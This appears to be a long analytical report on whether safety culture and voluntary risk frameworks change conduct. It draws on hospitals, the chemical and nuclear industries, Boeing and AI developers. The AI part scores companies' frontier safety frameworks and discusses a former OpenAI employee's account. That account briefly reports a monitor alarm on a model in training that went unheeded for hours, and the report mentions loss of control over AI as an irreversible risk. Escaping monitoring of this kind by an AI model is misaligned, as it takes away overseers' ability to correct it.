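The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world and reported in 2009 that deaths had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

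Ontario then introduced checklists throughout the province. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. Hospitals reported almost universal use. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The checklists may have had a modest benefit in Ontario, but not the near-halving of deaths seen in the first study.

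One explanation is that surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario made hospitals publish their rates of checklist use, which gave hospitals a reason to report high ones. Stephanie Russ and colleagues sent observers to operating theatres in five English hospitals. On average, teams checked about two-thirds of the items. A team member was missing in more than 40% of cases, and the team failed to pause or focus in more than 70%.

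The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that three months was too short for teams to learn to use the checklist properly. That may be true, but the eight hospitals in the first study also improved within months. If time was the obstacle in Ontario, something must have helped the first hospitals learn faster.

Local effort may explain the difference between the eight hospitals' results and Ontario's. The eight hospitals had leaders who wanted the checklist and trained people to use it, while Ontario's hospitals had to adopt one. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that included training and support. Their surgical death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. But hospitals that volunteer for a programme and complete it may also be improving in other ways.

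A Norwegian trial suggests that the checklist can help without such self-selection. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomly chose the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals introduced it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Together, these studies support a combination of the first and third explanations. The checklist helps when people use it properly, and getting them to do so takes local effort.

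Most research on changing safety culture in hospitals is weaker than these studies. Sallie Weaver and colleagues (2013) reviewed 33 studies of team training, executive visits to wards, and broader programmes. Culture or patient outcomes improved in 29 of them, but most only compared results before and after, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Judged that way, Matching Michigan would have appeared to cut infections in England by 60%. A larger review by Jeffrey Braithwaite and colleagues (2017) found that better culture went with better patient outcomes in about three-quarters of 62 studies, but most of the studies looked for associations and did not test attempts to change culture.

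### Whether attitudes or routines change first

There is little evidence that better attitudes lead people to behave differently, although training courses are usually based on that assumption. The improvement in pilots' attitudes faded after training, and the interns who watched videos about speaking up improved their attitudes but not their behaviour.

The reverse order, in which new routines and authority come first, has more support. Haugen's team also surveyed staff at one of the Norwegian hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, and only two of 12 aspects of safety culture changed significantly. If complications can fall that much while culture scores barely change, conduct can improve before attitudes do. In Michigan, infections in the typical unit fell to zero within three months, while the share of staff with a favourable view of the safety climate rose from about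 43% to 52% over two years. Those surveys were too far apart to show exactly when opinions changed.

General Motors closed its car factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of poor quality and labour disputes. The plant reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota and rehired most of the old workers, which makes it a useful comparison. Any worker who saw a problem could now pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the production line. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, recalled in 2010 that absenteeism fell from over 20% to about 2%, and that quality soon became the best in General Motors. He concluded that managers should change what workers do, and that the workers' thinking will then change too.

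Shook had helped to run the project. The workers also had new managers and greater job security, and they had recently been unemployed. General Motors struggled to reproduce the results at its other plants, where managers could install the cord but still discouraged people from using it to stop the line. Routines seem to change attitudes only if people see that using them is safe and has some effect.

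Someone with power also has to want the new routine enough to give some of it up. In the Navy, the admirals' attitudes changed first, after 129 people had died. They then gave independent engineers authority that programme managers could not override. For most of the workforce, however, the new authority and records came before any change in attitude.

Kroll and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the software industry. Google and other companies give an online service an "error budget", a limit on how much failure they will tolerate in a given period. Once a service has used up its budget, its developers have to delay new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. Engineers do not need to persuade their managers to accept each delay, because the managers agreed to the limit before they knew which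 launch it would affect. The arrangement works partly because customers notice when a service fails, which gives the company a commercial reason to accept the delay.

### How long changes take, and how they wear off

How long a change takes depends on what an organisation is trying to change. Michigan's intensive-care units adopted a few specific steps and saw results in three months. Airlines needed nearly two decades to turn crew resource management from an experimental seminar into an industry-wide requirement. NASA's consultants planned for the change to take three years, but the agency's handling of warning signs was still uneven after ten.

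Even established routines can lapse under pressure. American hospitals had been reducing catheter infections for years when the Covid-19 pandemic filled their intensive-care units. In the last quarter of 2020, the national measure of these infections was about 47% higher than a year earlier. Patients were sicker and kept catheters for longer, but hospitals were also short of staff and had less time for routine precautions.

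Success can also weaken a programme. By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE had gone more than 15 years without a loss, and a review group found what Sullivan calls "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to see the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy learned this from audits and a series of component failures, without losing another submarine.

Until 1986 the auditors examined only individual submarines. The Navy then extended the audits to every organisation in the programme, including its own headquarters, and repeated them every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors know the work and can take what they learn back to their own shipyards. Leveson reports that field staff also evaluate headquarters, whose managers must accept and resolve the findings like anyone else.

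## Do voluntary frameworks change conduct or only documents?

SUBSAFE audits are mandatory throughout the submarine programme, but a company can adopt the NIST framework without agreeing to any audit. If the company writes the policies and carries on as before, the result is what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its people do.

### Why documents can take the place of conduct

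In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the classic explanation of decoupling, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect to see them. They called these expectations myths because people assume that a proper organisation has such features and rarely check whether they help. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival.

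Conforming to a rule becomes harder when the rule gets in the way of the work. A company would look reckless if it abolished its safety review, but it might lose its market if the review held up every product. Managers can avoid the choice by keeping the review and making sure it has very little effect. They then have a reason to discourage close inspection. American schools were often used as an example. Administrators checked carefully that teachers had the right certificates but seldom watched them teach.

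Auditors often miss the gap between what an organisation documents and what it does. The accounting scholar Michael Power explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Checking the work is slow and takes expertise that auditors lack, so they check the organisation's system for controlling the work. At an AI developer, such an auditor would confirm that a red-team report exists, that someone signed it and that a committee discussed it, but not that the red team knew how to attack the model. Organisations learn to build systems that are easy to audit, and a clean audit may show little more than good record-keeping.

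The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not managers changed how they hired. Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

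Some of the structures did work, according to a study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) that used three decades of data on 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management, but the gains were larger in workplaces that made a particular person or committee responsible for progress. This suggests that a policy is more effective when it gives someone a job to do than when it describes an attitude.

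Decoupling can happen without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure failed to follow their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some gaps between policy and practice were deliberate and others were unplanned. The threat of a penalty may deter a company that is faking compliance, but a muddled company would still not know what to do.

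A company can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to this possibility in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call it "means–ends decoupling" and distinguish it from "policy–practice decoupling", in which people don't follow the policy. BP's refinery at Texas City reduced slips and cuts, but this did nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. An observer can detect policy–practice decoupling by watching people work. Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect because the observer must know whether the work reduces the danger, and for the worst dangers of AI there are not yet outcomes to show this.

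### Telling selection from effect

If safer companies are the ones that adopt a framework, it can look effective when it is not. Suppose that adopters had 4.0 injuries per 100 workers in the year before adoption and 3.6 in the year after, while non-adopters went from 5.0 to 4.6. Adopters could truthfully advertise that their injury rate fell by 10% after adoption, or that it is 22% below that of non-adopters. But the rate fell by 0.4 in both groups, and the adopters were already safer, so neither comparison shows that adoption reduced injuries.

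Economists remove both illusions by subtracting one group's change from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (3.6 − 4.0) − (4.6 − 5.0) = 0

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework. The choice of units can also change the result. A researcher who worked in percentages would report a small benefit from the same data, because adopters improved by 10% and the others by 8%. The method also fails if a company adopts the framework because it has a new chief executive who cares about safety and would probably have reduced injuries anyway.

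Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from joining a respectable programme, and if enough of them join, the programme will look harmful even if it is useful.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the most closely studied voluntary schemes. The main American trade association launched it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its roughly 180 members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

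*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that the codes set standards for inputs, not results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide the amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the reports. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

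King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their part of the industry. In the simpler analyses, they also improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left in those years. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could still have claimed progress.

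Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join but would not affect pollution at the plant under study, such as local pressure on the company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, membership then costs the company less, but that pressure does not make its Louisiana factory any cleaner. Using such factors, they estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the industry's average progress.

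The size of that increase is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and a different main measure, pollution per employee. It found no difference on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced members' pollution.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for selection, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme and that it prevented 69% of their accidents.

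That estimate needs caution because it implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as other plants. The method also gives a higher figure without the programme for accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes (6.70) than for all accidents, which is impossible because the first group is a subset of the second. The results are significant only at the 10% level. Matching members with similar non-members instead reduced the estimated effect from 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants to 0.66 fewer. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but probably fewer than two-thirds of them.

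Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the contrast with pollution. A company that avoids an explosion saves on insurance and liability, and its workers want to avoid one too, so closer attention from managers can do a lot to prevent one. Members' chief executives signed the annual reports and met every quarter, and at those meetings the leading companies pressed the laggards. Reducing toxic emissions takes expensive equipment, and companies could legally release several of the pollutants anyway. If this explanation is right, a voluntary framework works best as a reminder to do what is already in a company's interest. At an AI developer, it would do more to stop a chatbot from insulting customers than to prevent a rare harm that falls mostly on strangers.

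### Certificates and inspections

Responsible Care eventually required every participant to obtain independent certification, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates to 2005. Certification is also a distinguishing feature of OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety. To be certified, a company must set up procedures to identify hazards, train staff and review its own performance, and an outside body checks that it has done so. The standard does not set a maximum injury rate.

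*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that certified American workplaces already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones before certification. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the study estimated that certification then reduced cases by a further 20%. This is the best evidence that a standard made up of procedures can change what happens on a factory floor, but it concerns ordinary injuries and relies on employers' own records.

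Companies with the same certificate can behave differently. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China chose how fully to comply, based partly on whether customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers.

Government inspections are a useful comparison because regulators can choose workplaces at random, so employers don't decide whether to take part. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a plausible range from 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. A U.S. Department of Labor review of the study rates its evidence of cause and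 effect as moderate because the researchers did not know which other employers had been in the draw and had to build their own comparison group.

The 20% figure for certification is not directly comparable with the 9.4% for inspection, because a company seeking a certificate reorganises how it manages safety, whereas inspectors visit employers that did not ask for it. The inspection result is probably better evidence about reluctant companies, which are the ones a voluntary framework is least likely to reach.

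Inspections may also make voluntary promises more reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities that promise under threat may do so mainly to end the threat. Those with a poor record, where the public most needed self-policing to work, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

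### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, is the strongest case for self-regulation. Every US company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. The industry gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant. Some of its members are on loan from other plants, so they know what good work looks like. The team spends much of its time watching people operate and maintain the reactor. INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade, and the team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person. At an annual conference, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. James Ellis, a former head of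 INPO, lists industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

INPO does not publish the grades, which makes plant staff more willing to be frank with the visitors. But it also means the public has to trust INPO to act on what it finds, and INPO has sometimes been slow to do so. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not change enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

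Joseph Rees told this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the industry's belief that another accident anywhere could close every plant. That belief gave each company a reason to care about the others' standards. But Rees also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, and that one disclosure led to a shutdown. Most American utilities at the time were also regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor.

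Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from INPO, because all the companies joined at about the same time, leaving no group for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system can also miss serious damage. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure.

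Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls INPO "paperwork obsessed" and complains that its focus on safety culture leaves no room to consider cost. His criticism is a fair warning about any body whose only goal is to prevent accidents. The NRC evidently still values its partnership with INPO, since the two prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together.

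Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. Claims Journal (2010) reported that after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil industry created its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside the trade association that lobbies for the industry.

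### Boeing's safety management system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing responded with many reforms, including a permanent board safety committee, a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, a campaign named "Seek, Speak, & Listen" and the appointment of a chief aerospace safety officer. It also built a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that precautions work. The FAA ran a voluntary programme for such systems and in 2020 accepted Boeing's as meeting the relevant standards.

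Congress had meanwhile ordered an outside review. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel confirmed that Boeing's procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks. But it thought the writers had concentrated on satisfying those frameworks, and that an average employee could not work out his or her own role from the procedures. Boeing's only explanation for revising its main manual was "Major Rewrite". Many employees doubted that the system would last.

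The reporting channels had similar problems. Employees did not know which one to use and distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, so most preferred to tell their managers. These reports did not consistently reach the safety management system. The manager who decided an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's report. The panel saw plenty of attention to "Speak" in the campaign, but little or none to its other two verbs, "Seek" and "Listen".

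Boeing often measured activity. For example, it counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not test whether they had become competent. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Boeing had also reorganised the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf to protect them from pressure, but some still reported to their old supervisors. When the panel asked for evidence of a commitment to safety above all other priorities, Boeing provided nothing that matched its own descriptions.

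The panel did see some progress. Boeing's training had moved from theory to realistic scenarios, and a network of "champions" was teaching the system to colleagues. The panel did not compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so its findings don't show how unusual the confusion was.

Later findings have mostly supported its criticism. On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that the plug had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Workers had opened it for a repair, and nobody had made the record that Boeing's own procedure required. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also judged the company's voluntary safety management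 system inadequate.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve an aircraft that the colleague considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The same month, the FAA restored part of Boeing's authority to certify new aircraft as fit to fly, which suggests that it saw improvement. Boeing had said that Speak Up reports rose about 500% in early 2024, which could mean more trust, more problems or both.

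The FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020, but Boeing staff still could not explain it in 2023. An outside body's approval of a system's design can therefore be weak evidence that staff understand the system. Defenders of such systems can reasonably reply that four years is a short time to change a company of Boeing's size, and that its record might have been worse without the system. The FAA has since made safety management systems compulsory for the main aircraft manufacturers. This gives it the power to enforce them but will not by itself make inspectors check more than the manuals.

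### Whether stated aspirations can bind a company later

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that critics are too quick to condemn a gap between a company's words and its conduct, since companies often describe what they hope to become. A public statement gives employees and journalists something to quote when the company falls short, and managers may come to feel bound by words they first used for show. Companies will promise only what they already do if critics punish every gap.

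Responsible Care gives this argument some support. The chemical industry started with vague promises, researchers showed that members were not keeping them, and about 15 years after the programme began, the industry required outside certification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's article for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

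But that depended on unusual conditions. American law required chemical plants to publish their toxic emissions, so outsiders could check. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Companies can also weaken their stated aspirations. Boeing's safety policy said "we make safety our top priority" until August 2023, when the company changed it to "safety is our foundation", a
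 statement that is harder to hold the company to. American courts tend to treat general statements like these as harmless puffery, while regulators or investors can act on a specific false claim. A developer that promises "a safety-first mindset" therefore commits itself to much less than one that promises not to release a model until a named team has tested it.

### What the NIST framework lacks, and what state laws add

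The programmes with better results let outsiders check a company's work and gave the company a reason to care about the findings.

| | Who checks | What a poor result costs | Which regulator stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The members themselves | Pressure from other chief executives | Environmental and workplace safety agencies |
| OHSAS 18001 | Outside certifiers | The certificate | Workplace safety agencies |
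| INPO | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | A low grade, higher premiums, possibly a call to the NRC | The NRC, which can shut a plant |
| NIST AI RMF | The adopter, if anyone | Nothing under the framework | None for the framework itself |

NIST's framework most resembles early Responsible Care, but without the requirement for an annual report signed by the chief executive. It is also weaker than the voluntary programme Boeing joined, in which the FAA reviewed the system before accepting it. An adopter can fill some of these gaps, for instance by seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001 or letting a large customer audit its practices.

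Some states give companies a legal benefit for following the framework. A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company accused of a violation has a defence if it discovered the problem through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The profile suggests its own actions under Govern 4.1.

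Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a broader defence for companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. It covered both intentional and unintentional discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 under pressure to rewrite it, so the original text is a poor guide to what a company can rely on. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a similar defence to companies that suffer a data breach while following a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's.

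King and Lenox wrote that membership of a programme can serve as a form of insurance, because a company sued after an accident can say that it followed accepted practice. Laws that give members a legal defence make that insurance more valuable, so more companies have a reason to adopt the framework, including those that want only the protection. If judges look mainly at policies, as Edelman found in discrimination cases, these laws will reward companies for having the right documents.

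The Texas defence is better designed than that, because a company must have found the violation itself, which takes more than a policy. It could also lead a court to decide, perhaps for the first time, what it means to comply with something like Govern 4.1. A demanding judge might ask whether anyone had ever delayed a launch over safety, or what happened to the last engineer who objected. Companies would then have a reason to make sure such events happened and to record them.

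## What is known about risk culture inside AI developers?

Outsiders know much less about risk culture at AI developers than at nuclear operators or Dutch banks, because AI developers rarely face similar scrutiny. Nuclear inspectors can interview staff picked at random, and Dutch bank examiners can observe board discussions. Evidence about AI developers comes from their published policies, the accounts of employees who chose to speak, and a few decisions made in public view.

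### Scores drawn from company policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they would keep their most capable models from causing a catastrophe. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies that kept the promise (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It rated each framework on 65 criteria, using a scale from 0% (the framework does not mention the subject) to 100%. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%.

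Three of the criteria concern culture. For "tone from the top", a framework needs language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk. For "risk culture", it needs either a promise to build one or measures that help build one, such as training and safety drills. For "speak-up culture", it needs clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a workplace where people report breaches.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
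|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest because its framework describes building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security, which covers only part of the subject. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on speaking up because both let staff report breaches anonymously. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped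 G42 write its framework.

A company can score high on one criterion and low on another. NVIDIA scored 75% on risk culture and 10% on speaking up, while G42 scored 0% and 90%. Across the 12 companies, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.25, which is not statistically significant. The scores probably reflect mostly what each company thought to include in its framework, though the companies' cultures may instead be very uneven.

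Stelling and colleagues warn that commitments may not match practice, so their scores could be too high for a company that promises much and does little, and too low for one that does more than it publishes. Both errors probably affect this table. xAI has the second-highest average for culture, but it is also the study's example of a company that did not follow through. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, after committing in its framework to share such results. OpenAI lost marks because the study assessed only frameworks, and OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is in its separate Raising Concerns Policy.

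Companies also have a legal reason to write little about culture. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises regular safety drills therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor making no such promise avoids. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may create liability, but argue that frameworks exist to make companies accountable.

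Ratings that draw on other evidence rank the companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which also looks beyond frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, so SaferAI's scores for Anthropic are out of date. A 2026 revision of the study mentions the new policy but does not score it.

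### What SaferAI borrowed from older industries

The 65 criteria come from an ideal framework that SaferAI published earlier, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It takes much of its structure from a review of risk management across industries, and it borrows probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers using this method start with an event such as a burst pipe and trace what could follow, then start with a disaster and work backwards to what could cause it. They can then estimate the likelihood of a whole sequence from the likelihood of each step.

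The framework borrows three features from corporate governance: a named owner for each risk, board oversight, and auditors independent enough to challenge decisions. Banks had all three before the 2008 financial crisis, so copying them does not guarantee that anyone will listen to an objection.

An explicit risk tolerance may be the most useful idea to borrow for Govern 4.1. The FAA, for example, limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer with an explicit limit like this, and in the later study every company scored below 25% on defining one. A limit would let an engineer who thinks a launch is too dangerous argue that it would break the company's rule, instead of having only her own judgement to set against her manager's.

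An AI developer's risk estimates would be much less reliable than those in aviation, because airlines have decades of flight data and the developer would have to rely heavily on experts' estimates of events that have never happened. A company that wanted to launch could choose optimistic experts, much as Silicon Valley Bank chose an optimistic assumption about its depositors. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation.

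### The European code's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union has described a good culture in more detail than NIST has. The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its measures asks developers of the most capable models to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators:

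- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
- Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
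- The company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against staff who share information about serious risks with the authorities.

The first three resemble the Financial Stability Board's indicators for banks. The survey and the use of reporting channels go further than the Playbook's suggestions for Govern 4.1, because they would require a company to learn what its staff think and do, not just write a policy.

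The seven indicators are only examples, and the Code sets no pass mark for any of them. A company runs its own survey and does not have to publish the results.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the culture measure, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all of them when they sell in Europe. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which can demand further information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

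The Code therefore has a regulator behind it, unlike NIST's framework. The Commission would still struggle to punish a company for a poor culture alone, because it would have to connect the culture to a breach of the Act. The measure is more likely to matter after an incident, when officials could ask a signatory for its survey results and how it handled the reports it had received.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

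David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, and on 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's current safety framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

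Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The growth in failures is the more important point, because if better safeguards halve the chance of a failure while the damage from each one grows tenfold, the expected damage is still five times as large.

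One example was the Hugging Face hack. Later, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article on the essay, gives that account and also reports Robinson's claim that he never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing.

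Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and that people seldom had time to consider major changes. The busy nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study had the same problem. He wanted AI developers to operate more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

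The industries that Robinson admires also learned by trial and error, since both INPO and crew resource management began after accidents. OpenAI can reasonably argue that users find problems its own testers would miss. Trial and error becomes indefensible only where a single failure could be irreversible, an argument Stelling and colleagues make about AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Robinson's case is therefore stronger for the most capable models than for ordinary products.

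OpenAI replied that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. If these measures work, they would address some of the failures he described, but they would not give staff more time between launches.

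### What employees' accounts can and cannot show

Jan Leike had made a similar criticism when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He and Robinson were both senior, worked on different parts of safety, and spoke out more than two years apart, so purely personal grievance is a less likely explanation.

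Insiders are most useful when they supply facts that others can check. OpenAI could disprove Robinson's claim about experience by naming someone in a relevant role who had worked in aviation safety or at a nuclear plant. It could also check its logs to see how long the training run continued after the alarm. Robinson's judgement that the culture is "broken" is much harder to test, because he had no survey of his colleagues and no second company to compare with OpenAI.

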